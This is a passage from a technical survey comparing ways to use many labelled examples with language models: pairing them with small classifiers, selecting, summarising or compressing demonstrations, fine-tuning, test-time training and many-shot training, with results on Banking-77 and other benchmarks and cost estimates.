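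Once a large model had been fine-tuned on the reviews, giving it the small model's label lowered its score. Beno also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with ELECTRA's labels in the training prompts, but it still scored lower than when fine-tuned without them. After one pass through the training data, it followed ELECTRA 96% of the time. ELECTRA had trained on the same reviews, so its labels were probably more accurate on them than on new reviews, and GPT-4o-mini may have learned to rely on those labels too much. Five passes reduced the copying and raised the score, but not to the level of the model fine-tuned without labels.

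Running both models on every query also costs more than running only the small one. Beno describes an alternative from 2024 in which RoBERTa answers alone when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a large model. This avoids paying for the large model on easy queries and should keep much of SuperICL's benefit, since GPT-3.5 overrode RoBERTa mainly when RoBERTa's confidence was low.

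### Tables, specialist data and current models

Small models have kept a clearer advantage on tables of numbers, such as loan records. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) calls prompted language models unsuited to this task and finds tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees, hard to beat. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) finds that methods based on language models do best when labelled data are extremely scarce. It also describes TabPFN, a transformer that learns in context from labelled table rows without converting them to text. TabPFN outperformed tree ensembles on small datasets, so in-context learning can work well for tables if the model's training suits them.

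A language model given a tree ensemble's forecast can be less accurate than the ensemble alone. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, Yang (2024) asked GPT-3.5 which borrowers would fail to repay their loans. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 55.3% without help and 58.5% when the prompt included the forecast of XGBoost, a tree ensemble. A more elaborate prompt that asked for a discussion among several imagined experts raised this to 62.7%, but XGBoost alone scored 64.3%.

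GPT-3.5 added some information about profits. Yang looked for the best weighted average of GPT-3.5's forecast of each loan's return and a second tree model's forecast. GPT-3.5's weight was 5.19%, which was small but statistically significant. Averaging the two forecasts outside the prompt would use this information without letting GPT-3.5 replace the better forecast.

Combining the models can also provide explanations. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlightLLM, a system built to identify hard landings and explain them in terms of the pilot's actions. CatBoost, another tree ensemble, predicts from the last 30 seconds of flight data whether a landing was hard. The prompt contains CatBoost's label and probability, the measurements described in words, and the most similar normal and hard landings from past flights. The language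 model then gives its own label, the reasons for it, and what would have changed the outcome.

FlightLLM's accuracy was competitive on a dataset of 704 flights. However, the main comparison covers seven other methods but doesn't include CatBoost on its own, so it can't show whether the language model improved CatBoost's predictions or only explained them. The same omission made the SQuAD result hard to interpret. *BoostLLM* (2026) gives the language model more of what a tree ensemble has learned by describing the sequence of tests that led to each prediction, but it also fine-tunes the language model.

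For text, trained encoders still beat short prompts in some recent comparisons. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a study of German climate news, BERT trained on thousands of examples beat a large model prompted with eight examples by five F1 points. *ReFineG* (2025) combined BERT with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that also reads images, to identify names in social media posts and match them to parts of images. The combination scored 13.47 F1 points more than GPT-4o and 7.3 more than an earlier supervised system. But the researchers also trained BERT on synthetic examples, so the pairing may not explain the whole gain.

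None of these studies tests a frontier model from late 2026, and the advantage could well be smaller now. GPT-4o already gained almost nothing over ELECTRA Large, and a more accurate large model might do better without the small model's mistakes in its prompt. A small model should remain useful where thousands of examples define a pattern that general knowledge doesn't supply, such as a bank's own rules for sorting messages, although a frontier model can now read all those examples directly. Researchers could test whether the small model still helps by giving Claude Fable 5.2 the whole Banking-77 training set in one test and a trained encoder's prediction in another, then comparing both scores with the encoder's own.

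## Choosing, summarising or compressing the demonstrations

A developer can also shorten the prompt without training a separate classifier, by replacing the full set of demonstrations with a selection of them, a written summary, or a set of vectors computed from them. A selection keeps some examples word for word. A summary keeps general advice but almost none of the examples. The vectors combine information from all the demonstrations in a form that only the model can use.

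### Retrieved and random examples

Retrieval searches a labelled pool for the examples most similar to each query, and it helps most when the prompt is short. On Banking-77, Bertsch and colleagues found that examples retrieved with BM25, a word-matching formula, beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500. A single random example has only about a one-in-77 chance of coming from the right category.

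Some of this narrowing is inevitable, because the two kinds of prompt share more examples as they grow and would hold the same ones if they included the entire pool. BM25 also runs out of examples that share any words with the query, and the researchers then filled the remaining places at random.

Retrieval makes good use of a small context window because it searches all the labelled data for the few examples that fit. The original Llama-2, with a 4,096-token window, reached 93.2% on Banking-77 with retrieved examples. The 80,000-token version reached 88.1% with random examples, although its longest prompts were about 12 times as long. Retrieval still helped the long-window model, adding 2.6 to 5.0 points on the five classification datasets at the greatest prompt length.

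In Upasani and colleagues' Banking-77 tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was highest with the 77 examples whose embeddings were most similar to the query's. Accuracy fell as they added more examples chosen this way, and random selection was more accurate than retrieval in long prompts.

They also took the same number of similar examples from every category. One per category, or 77 in all, gave 83.4%, slightly more than the 82.3% from 5,390 random examples. Seventy per category gave only 67.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to redundancy, but 70 per category is more than half of the training set, so this selection can't be much more repetitive than a random one of the same size. Order is another possible cause, because if the prompt listed the retrieved examples one category at a time, accuracy would have fallen as it did with other sorted prompts.

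On other tasks, retrieval has a smaller advantage or none. In *Seeing the Unseen*, retrieval's lead in detecting illicit promotion narrowed from about 32 examples onward. Chung and colleagues found that using similar questions as demonstrations lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, where similar questions can need different solutions.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek et al., 2024) has the broadest comparison. It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarization, reasoning and classification, for 54 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows how often each selection method beat random choice by a statistically significant margin.

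| Selection method | All tasks | Classification only |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the query | 5 of 54 | 3 of 15 |
| As varied as possible | 7 of 54 | 6 of 15 |
| Sorted from easy to hard | 3 of 54 | 2 of 15 |
| Hard examples only | 3 of 54 | 2 of 15 |

In total, 18 of the 216 results were significant, when chance alone would produce roughly five to eleven. Thirteen of the 18 were in classification, so selection may help there. Small gains elsewhere could have gone unnoticed, because the translation and summarization results come from only three runs each. On Banking-77, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.8% with random examples and 88.6% with the best of the four methods.

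Baek and colleagues found that adding examples helped more than selecting them better. For each task whose examples didn't fill the context window, they had Gemini write 3,000 new ones and kept the better half. Adding these raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score from 57.4 to 60.1, while using the best selection method for each dataset gave 58.6. But when they lengthened prompts by repeating examples, performance generally began to fall once the prompt took up more than 25% of the window.

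Retrieval also costs more per query than a fixed set, because the retrieved examples can't be read from the cache. With Claude Fable 5.2, a new input token costs 40 times as much as a cached one. Seventy-seven retrieved Banking-77 examples therefore cost about 1.7 cents per query, the same as 3,080 cached examples from a fixed set.

### Choosing one set for every query

A fixed set of demonstrations avoids this problem, and it doesn't have to be chosen at random. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, look for a small set that would teach a model roughly what the whole training set would.

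They take a small model, such as Qwen2.5-3B, and place a few trainable vectors where the demonstrations would normally go. They train these vectors on the full training set for ten passes, leaving the model's weights unchanged. At the start and after each pass, they record a gradient for every example, which describes how that example alone would change the vectors. They then search for the n examples that minimize

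‖average gradient of the whole training set − average gradient of the n chosen examples‖

There are too many possible sets to check them all, so the program adds one example at a time, always the one that brings the two averages closest together, and then tries up to 32 swaps. Because it evaluates the set as a whole, it is less likely to choose an example that duplicates one already in the set.

With 128 examples, using the chosen sets instead of random ones raised the average score on nine datasets from 54.0 to 58.9 for Llama-3-70B and from 53.2 to 58.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. Much of this gain came from MNLI, the inference task, where Qwen2.5-72B rose from 58.2% to 77.3%. On the other eight datasets, Qwen2.5-72B gained an average of 3.1 points. Sets chosen with the small Qwen model raised the average scores of five commercial models by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

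The advantage shrank in longer prompts, as it does for retrieval. With 1,024 examples, Qwen2.5-72B gained 3.9 points on MNLI, 1.5 on a task that involves choosing the most likely ending to a text, and less than 0.2 on two tasks that involve turning requests into formal instructions. Choosing 128 examples from MNLI's 50,000 took almost four hours, mostly on eight high-end graphics processors, but a developer has to do this only once per task.

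Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by adding four retrieved examples after the fixed 128, which improved results on most datasets. The service can cache the fixed examples and process only the four new ones, so this method provides some of the benefit of retrieval with much less computation.

### Choosing how many examples each query needs

*AdapShot*, by Ou and colleagues, varies the number of examples as well as their selection. Their pilot tests suggested that no single number suits every model and task. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the same model scored between 50% and 60% however many examples it was given. Qwen2.5-7B did best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples.

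For each query, *AdapShot* ranks the pool by how strongly the query attends to each example, then adds examples in small steps. After each step, a short probe asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer. The program computes the entropy of the two possible replies:

H = −p(Yes) log p(Yes) − p(No) log p(No)

H is high when the model is undecided between the two. The method uses the smallest number of examples that brings H down to a set threshold. For one reading-comprehension question with a threshold of 0.65, H was between 0.67 and 0.70 with 4, 8, 12 and 16 examples. It first fell below the threshold at 28 examples, to 0.62, so the model answered with 28.

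One weakness of the formula is that H is just as low when the model is confident that it can't answer, so a confident "No" would also end the search.

*AdapShot* avoids the repeated computation that retrieval usually requires. It computes each example's keys and values once, separately from the other examples, and joins the stored ones needed for each query. The models it uses rotate each key by an amount that depends on its token's position, so when an example moves to a new place in the prompt, *AdapShot* rotates its stored keys by the difference. Without this correction, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.9% to 45.6%.

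With the correction, Qwen2.5-7B did better on all seven tasks than with any fixed number of examples, by 3.9 to 33.4 points. It was also 2.5 times as fast as with 64 fixed examples and more than five times as fast as with 512. However, the scores for fixed numbers of examples look unreliable. With no examples, the model got only 13.6% on simple arithmetic word problems, and its accuracy on another mathematics test fell from 48.3% with 256 examples to 23.2% with 512. Ou and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, so many of these failures may be format errors.

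The comparison also doesn't show whether varying the number of examples caused the gains, because no test used *AdapShot*'s own ranking with a fixed number. The high accuracy is surprising, since examples that couldn't attend to one another were almost useless in the block-attention experiments.

### Written advice in place of examples

Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the demonstrations into a cheat sheet instead of selecting among them. The model was given 100 or 150 demonstrations with worked solutions and identified the ones that were hardest for it. It then wrote notes for answering similar questions without the examples, leaving out anything that was easy for it. For each new query, the prompt contained only the notes, two demonstrations to show the answer format, and the question.

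The sheets are ordinary text, so a person can read what the model has extracted. In one task, the model has to pick the film most like several others. The sheet for this task includes advice to match the films' decade, genre and fame, and a list of 15 titles to choose when in doubt, including *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Lion King*. This advice reflects how the test's creators chose their answers as much as which films are alike.

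The table gives average results for the eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which GPT-4.1 had benefited from long prompts.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 random examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples retrieved by shared words | 86.9% | 2,024 |
| 8 examples retrieved by embedding | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |
| All 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |

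The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of the gain from the full set while using 95% fewer tokens. The tasks have 787 test questions in total, so chance could account for the one-point differences among the sheet, the better retrieval method and the full set.

The savings are clearer. On a task of evaluating true-or-false expressions, input for 100 questions cost $1.20 with all the examples and $0.07 with the sheet, even with cached tokens discounted in both cases. Total time fell from 288 seconds to 159. Writing the sheet takes one query with the full set of examples. Most of the sheets also helped a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

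A summary can turn a tendency in the examples into a bad rule. In one task, the model must decide who a pronoun refers to, and the correct answer is sometimes "ambiguous". The summary included advice to use knowledge of the world, which led the model to assume, for instance, that a meeting with a director took place in the director's office. Honda and colleagues replaced that advice with an instruction to use only the information in the sentence, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. Correcting a list of 150 demonstrations in this way would be much harder.

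*Prompt-Level Distillation* (Badhe and Shah, 2026) adds a step that tests and corrects the advice. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, explains the correct answer to each training example and rewrites the explanation as a general rule. A program groups similar rules and discards those that fit no group, and Gemini 3 Pro merges each group into one instruction. A smaller model then tries the instructions on the training data. Gemini 3 Pro revises them after seeing a sample of the smaller model's mistakes and successes, and the cycle repeats until the error rate on separate validation examples stops improving.

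When deciding what a contract implies, the small model Gemma-3 4B had a macro F1 of 0.67 with no examples and 0.70 with five random ones. The merged instructions raised this to 0.81, and the corrections to 0.83. On logic puzzles, the final instructions raised accuracy only from 67% to 70%. Badhe and Shah drew their rules from about 7,000 examples for each task but compared them with prompts of five examples, so the results don't show how a summary compares with a many-shot prompt.

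### Vectors in place of examples

An early alternative was to store the examples outside the prompt. LongMem, a 2023 system, kept the keys and values of earlier text in a memory bank, and a small trained network looked up the relevant ones for each new input. The main model's weights stayed fixed. The memory bank avoided the context limit, but it still had to store an entry for every token.

Learned compression reduces the number of entries. Most of the early methods that *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reviews train a model to pack a text into a few vectors, which replace tokens in the prompt. Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, adapted one such method, ICAE, to prompts with many demonstrations. The original version of ICAE did worse than leaving examples out.

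MemCom compresses the demonstrations using two extra copies of the language model. One copy processes the demonstrations, and the other processes a fixed number of memory tokens, which are trainable vectors rather than words. At every layer, the memory tokens attend to the first copy's internal representations of the demonstrations, producing a separate set of compressed vectors for that layer. The original model, whose weights never change, attends to these compressed vectors instead of the demonstrations.

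The compressor learns from ordinary web text. For Mistral-7B, the researchers took passages of 8,000 tokens, compressed roughly the first 6,000, and trained the compressor so that the original model could predict the rest. They first trained only the new attention modules and the memory tokens, then both copies in full.

The test used 6,000 tokens of demonstrations, balanced across categories. The table compares the method with using fewer demonstrations, where the model reads the same number of tokens or vectors in both cases. The averages cover five classification tasks, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

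| Compression | Tokens or vectors read | Banking-77, fewer examples | Banking-77, compressed | Average, fewer examples | Average, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 83.5 | | 85.6 | |
| 3 times | 2,048 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| 6 times | 1,024 | 59.2 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
| 8 times | 768 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

In Khatri and colleagues' tests, compressing the examples eightfold lost less than five points on average, while truncating them to the same length lost 16. The truncated prompts were bound to do badly on Banking-77, because only about 28 examples fit into 768 tokens, which leaves at least 49 of the 77 categories without one. The study didn't compare the compressor with retrieving 28 examples for each query, which would have been a harder test.

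The method was less reliable with a smaller model, Gemma2-2B. On a set of commands to a digital assistant, threefold compression lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 53.8%, while dropping two-thirds of the examples lowered it only to 65.0%. Compression also did poorly in early tests of translation from rare languages, where the model needs the exact words in the examples.

Training also takes a lot of compute. Each of the two stages used about 80 billion tokens and ran on 512 of Google's specialized chips. Most of the benefit for Mistral-7B came from the first stage. The trained compressor can process examples of a new task without further training, but it works only with the model it was built for.

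*Training Transformers for KV Cache Compressibility* (2026) describes two newer methods that don't need a general compressor. Cartridges optimizes a small cache for each text, and Attention Matching constructs a smaller set of keys and values that preserves the model's attention behavior.

*MILO* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses standard matrix algebra to shrink the cache of a many-shot prompt. In each attention head, the keys for a block of examples form a table with B rows, one per token, and d columns. If many rows are similar, the product of smaller tables can approximate the original. Storing the smaller tables takes about r × (B + d) numbers instead of B × d, where r is the number of components kept. With d = 128, a block of 64 Banking-77 examples has about 1,750 rows, and keeping 60 components halves the storage. MILO keeps more components for blocks that are harder to approximate.

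Zhao and colleagues found that the cache became more redundant as they added examples, so longer prompts should be easier to compress. With Qwen2.5 models, MILO cut cache memory by up to 50% and raised processing speed by up to 1.8 times, with almost no loss of accuracy. MILO compresses far less than MemCom, which achieves an eightfold reduction, but it doesn't need the 80 billion tokens of training that MemCom does.

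### The three approaches on Banking-77

Retrieval and learned compression both have published results on Banking-77, but Honda and colleagues didn't test their cheat sheets on it. The models and scoring methods differ between rows of the table, so comparisons are useful only within a row.

| What the model reads | Model | Accuracy | Same model without the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples filling 4,096 tokens | Llama-2-7B | 92.4% | 56.4% with random examples of the same length |
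| The most similar example from each category, about 2,100 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.4% | 82.3% with 5,390 random examples |
| 768 vectors made from 6,000 tokens of examples | Mistral-7B | 75.4% | 83.5% with all 6,000 tokens |

Retrieval has the best results here, as expected on a task where a close match often gives the answer. A summary would probably lose more on Banking-77 than on the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, because a sheet of about 2,000 tokens has room for only 26 tokens per category, roughly the length of one demonstration. It could still help by explaining how to tell similar categories apart, such as late cards and questions about delivery times.

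Commercial services generally accept text but not a user's own vectors, so MemCom, MILO and *AdapShot* are practical only with models that developers run themselves. With Claude Fable 5.2, the 77 retrieved examples would cost about 1.7 cents per query, and reading the entire training set from the cache would cost about 5.5 cents. A sheet the length of Honda and colleagues' prompts would cost about 1.6 cents if the service processed it afresh each time, or 0.04 cents from the cache. For a bank with millions of messages to sort, that difference might justify losing a few points of accuracy.

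## Training the model on the examples

Fine-tuning uses the examples to change the model's weights, which selecting, summarising and compressing demonstrations all leave unchanged. A training program runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct outputs, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. It usually goes through the whole dataset several times. Afterwards the prompt needs to contain only the query, so the context window no longer limits the number of examples.

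Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each task needs its own copy of the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns, the adapted model replaces it with

W + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. One copy of the model can serve many tasks by switching adapters.

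### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

Agarwal et al. (2024) reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that many-shot prompting performs about as well as fine-tuning. Bertsch and colleagues compared the two in more detail by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, the base model for their long-context versions, on subsets of their five classification datasets. They gave the model an output layer with one score per category, so it couldn't produce an invalid answer.

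With small training sets, prompting was generally more accurate than LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the accuracy of the longest prompts, even when trained on more examples. Full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in a prompt gave the highest accuracy on most datasets. Fine-tuning was weakest on tasks with many categories. On Clinic-150, which has the most categories, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

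Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a classifier with more categories needs more data. The way they set up the output layer may also have contributed, because each category's initial values came from the first token of its name. "Card arrival" and "card not working" would have started out identical, whereas a prompt includes the full names.

The comparison favored fine-tuning in another respect, because the researchers trained for 30 passes, checked accuracy on the test set after each one, and reported the highest. Prompting's wins are therefore convincing, although the researchers tuned the LoRA settings only on Banking-77, and better settings might have narrowed the gap on other datasets.

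The same study has a result relevant to forgetting. Nearly all the fine-tuned models labelled their own training examples perfectly. To see whether prompted models could do the same, the researchers tested them on messages already in the prompt with their labels. The 80,000-token Llama-2 got 95.0% right with 10 examples in the prompt and 97.9% with 250. It sometimes failed to copy a label, but it did not fail more often as the prompt grew.

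On other kinds of task, fine-tuning can work better than prompting even when examples are few. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on Gemma 3 4B, using the same 64 or 128 examples for each. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better than prompting on two planning puzzles, one about rearranging blocks and the other about routing deliveries. On general-knowledge questions, extra examples made little difference.

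On part-of-speech labelling, prompting improved from 83.5% with one example to 89.4% with 128, and fine-tuning on 128 examples did about as well. Both methods did poorly on a harder grammatical task, identifying the word that governs each word in a sentence. Prompting reached only 9.6%. Full fine-tuning soon got every training example right, but even with 1,024 training examples it scored only about 20% on new sentences.

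### When training costs less than prompting

Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the program must also work backwards through the model to find how each layer's inputs and weights affected the error, at about two operations each. If the model has P weights, the examples contain N tokens and training makes E passes over them, then

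cost of training = 6 × P × N × E

cost of rereading the examples for Q queries = 2 × P × N × Q

Fine-tuning and many-shot prompting use the same amount of compute when Q = 3E, where Q is the number of queries and E is the number of training passes. With the 30 passes that Bertsch and colleagues used, full fine-tuning takes less compute than prompting after 90 queries. LoRA takes less after about 60, because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights.

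This leaves out attention, which takes little compute in training on short separate examples but a lot in a long prompt. A key-value cache lowers the compute for prompting by much more than attention raises it, because after the first query the only compute the examples still require is attention to their stored tokens. The table uses the operation counts given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, with 128,000 tokens of examples and 30 passes of full fine-tuning.

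| How the prompted model handles the examples | Queries after which training is cheaper |
|---|---|
| Rereads them each time, ignoring attention | 90 |
| Rereads them each time, including attention | 29 |
| Reads them from a cache, with 27 tokens per query and answer | about 98,000 |
| Reads them from a cache, with 5,000 tokens per query and answer | about 530 |

When the examples are cached, the break-even point hardly depends on how many there are, because the compute needed for training and for attending to the cached tokens both grow in proportion to that number. The length of the answer matters much more. A bank sorting messages into categories could run tens of thousands of queries before reaching the break-even point, while a reasoning model, which writes long answers, would reach it after a few hundred.

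Counting operations underestimates the work the cache adds, because the computer must also move the stored keys and values from memory for each token it generates. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that training on 4,096 examples may still be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when efficient inference is the priority.

### Training briefly at test time

Prompting and training can also be combined. In test-time training, a program trains a temporary adapter on the few examples that come with a new task, uses it to answer, and then discards it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, using ten examples per task.

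The researchers turned the ten examples into practice prompts by holding one out as the query and using the other nine as demonstrations. They made 40 shuffled versions and trained a LoRA adapter to predict the outputs, including those of the demonstrations. The adapted model then answered the real queries with the examples still in its prompt.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9% |
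| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% |
| Training on separate input-output pairs | 51.5% |
| Training on practice prompts in one order | 55.7% |
| Training on practice prompts in 40 orders | 57.8% |

Training on the pairs separately, as in ordinary fine-tuning, scored only one point higher than prompting, so most of the gain came from practice at using demonstrations. The gain was largest on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating true-or-false expressions, which takes several steps of calculation.

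*Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) proves that a single training step can help a one-layer linear transformer, a simplified model like those in the earlier theory. Neither result shows how much the method would improve on a prompt that already holds a thousand examples. The computation would be manageable for a whole task, since 40 practice prompts with 1,000 Banking-77 examples contain about 1.1 million tokens. But the examples stay in the prompt, so the method doesn't free any space in the context window.

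Training can also improve performance with text that lowers it in a prompt. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51.4% of its tasks without a written summary, 54.3% when the researchers trained the summary into an adapter, and 49.3% when they put the same text in the prompt. They attribute the drop to competition for attention with the agent's growing record of its actions. The differences are small, and the summary was a plan rather than a set of labelled examples.

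### Distilling a long prompt into a cache

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. Here the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher has the long text in its prompt. The student can store what it learns in new weights or, as in *Cartridges* (2025), in a small trained key-value cache.

The method divides the text into chunks and has the model write practice conversations about each one. The teacher reads the relevant chunk and the student reads only the small cache. For every token in the conversations, training adjusts the cache to reduce

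KL( p(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ p(next token | cache, conversation so far) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. As *Cartridges++* (2026) explains, only the keys and values in the cache change, and the model's weights stay frozen. Unlike the learned compressors described earlier, this requires a separate training run for each text.

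*Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports compression ratios of 10 to 100. At those ratios, 100,000 tokens of examples would take up between 0.13 and 1.3 gigabytes in Llama-3.1-8B instead of 13.1. The source text can also be longer than the context window. *Cartridges* describes a cache made for an eight-billion-weight Llama model from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. Storing the text in a LoRA adapter instead gave worse results, both on questions about the text and on unrelated ones.

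A trained cache reportedly keeps the quality of ordinary prompting over a wide range of questions, but the tests used documents rather than labelled demonstrations. Many-shot accuracy may be harder to preserve. A teacher that reads 50 of the bank's messages at a time can only show the student how to answer with 50 examples. To pass on the benefit of 5,000, the teacher would probably have to read all of them at once, so the context window would again be a limit during training.

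### Generating an adapter directly

A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another, can avoid a separate training run for each task. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one to turn a text into a LoRA adapter in a single pass. The language model reads the text followed by a fixed number of trainable memory tokens, and the hypernetwork converts the internal states of those tokens at every layer into the adapter's weights. The model can then answer questions about the text without having it in the prompt.

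According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), an earlier system, Doc-to-LoRA, generates the adapter weights for each layer separately, which ignores how the layers work together. The paper's method generates the weights for all layers jointly. *LatentSkill* (2026) applies weight generation to written instructions for agents, and *vSFT* (2026) points out that developers can store and edit adapters as ordinary text and generate the weights only when they need them.

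The main attraction of using a hypernetwork to produce the adapter is that it takes less compute than training. Reading the examples once takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with 180 for 30 passes of training. Even with the hypernetwork's extra work, the adapter could save more compute within a few queries than was used to produce it.

It is unclear how much many-shot accuracy would be preserved, because *SHINE* focuses on questions about the content of a text. Recalling a fact from a document is different from learning the boundary between two categories. The fixed number of memory tokens may also limit accuracy, since 5,000 examples would have to fit into the same number of tokens as 50 examples.

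### Training a model to use many demonstrations

A developer can also train a model to be better at many-shot prompting in general, rather than training it on one task's examples. Li, Gong and colleagues made an early attempt in *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023). At a time when most models could read only 2,048 tokens, they trained a model called EVALM on ordinary text in sequences of 8,192 tokens, then on sequences filled with solved examples from many tasks.

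For the larger version, with 1.3 billion weights, this second stage raised average many-shot accuracy on ten datasets from 57.0% to 59.4%, while accuracy without examples fell from 49.6% to 47.8%. A smaller version trained on sequences of about 16,000 tokens kept improving on TREC up to 768 demonstrations, or about 15,000 tokens. Its accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 tokens, just beyond its training length, although EVALM could process 256,000 tokens without running out of memory.

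*You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a recent successor from Google, trained Mistral-7B on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens from about 30 datasets. Every output in a prompt was a training target, so the model learned from a single sequence to answer with no demonstrations, with one, and so on up to the full set. The paper then tested the model on datasets left out of training. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of demonstrations, and the last row shows LoRA adapters trained on each test task.

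| Training | Clinic-150 | Banking-77 | Inference | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 55.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| Other tasks, no demonstrations | 88.6% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Other tasks, five demonstrations | 96.1% | 87.2% | 83.9% | 82.2% |
| Other tasks, many demonstrations | 97.5% | 89.8% | 86.8% | 84.5% |
| The test task itself | 97.8% | 91.2% | 87.5% | 85.2% |

Many-shot training came within 1.4 points of a dedicated adapter on all four. The rise from 55.8% on Banking-77 is misleading, though, because Bertsch and colleagues used constrained decoding to get 86.8% from a slightly older Mistral-7B with no extra training. Much of the improvement was probably in writing valid category names, which would also explain why training without any demonstrations achieved most of it.

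He et al. estimate that training took 70 hours, compared with about one hour for each dedicated adapter. By that estimate, many-shot training saves time only for a developer with more than 70 tasks. Zhang et al. (2025), in *More is not always better?*, describe another many-shot training method, with a benchmark of 50 tasks and up to 350 demonstrations.

The clearest evidence that training can move the point of saturation comes from tasks on tables of numbers. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about three million artificial classification tasks. A program generated each task from a random network of causes and effects, and the model had to label new rows after reading up to 1,024 labelled ones. In a warm-up stage, the model learned from cases that a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, had labelled correctly. The table shows average accuracy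 on real datasets whose column names were removed.

| Labelled rows | Qwen2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM | GPT-5 mini | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8% | 58.4% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 70.0% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| 512 | 60.1% | 75.3% | 62.5% | 77.7% |

Between 64 and 512 rows, the original Qwen model gained 2.9 points, the trained one gained 5.3, and the random forest gained 6.3. The random forest's gain shows that the extra rows contained useful information, so the original model's curve was nearly flat because of how it used the examples. The Banking-77 results don't prove the same, because models already reach about 90% there.

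### Matching a fine-tuned classifier with a bounded number of examples

If prompting can come so close to fine-tuning, it would be useful to know how many examples that takes. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, gives a theorem for a simple case, in which the fine-tuned model is a linear classifier with two categories. It assigns an input x the probability

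σ(w·x + b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

of belonging to the first category, where training has set the weights w and the constant b.

For each query, the method selects k training examples, such as the ones closest to it, and puts them in the base model's prompt. The theorem states that if k is on the order of

(1/ε²) × log(1/δ)

then the prompted model's probability differs from the classifier's by at most ε + η, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples doesn't depend on the size of the training set or on how many numbers describe each input. Sharma doesn't give the constant in front. If it were 1, matching the classifier to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 300 examples, and matching it to within 0.01 would take about 30,000. A second theorem uses one fixed set for every query and needs on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the number of values in an input.

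The first theorem relies on two strong assumptions. One is that the base model, given k examples, already behaves like a linear classifier trained on them, with an error made up of a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and a remainder η. The other is that a classifier trained on only those k examples is close to one trained on all the examples. The proof adds the two errors.

The second assumption can easily fail. If all the nearest examples have the same label, they provide little information about where the boundary is. The first assumption takes for granted much of what a developer would want to know. The term η covers every way a real model falls short, including sensitivity to the order of the examples, and the theorem sets no limit on it. If a model failed to use some of the examples in long prompts, η would increase with k.

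### What fine-tuning can erase

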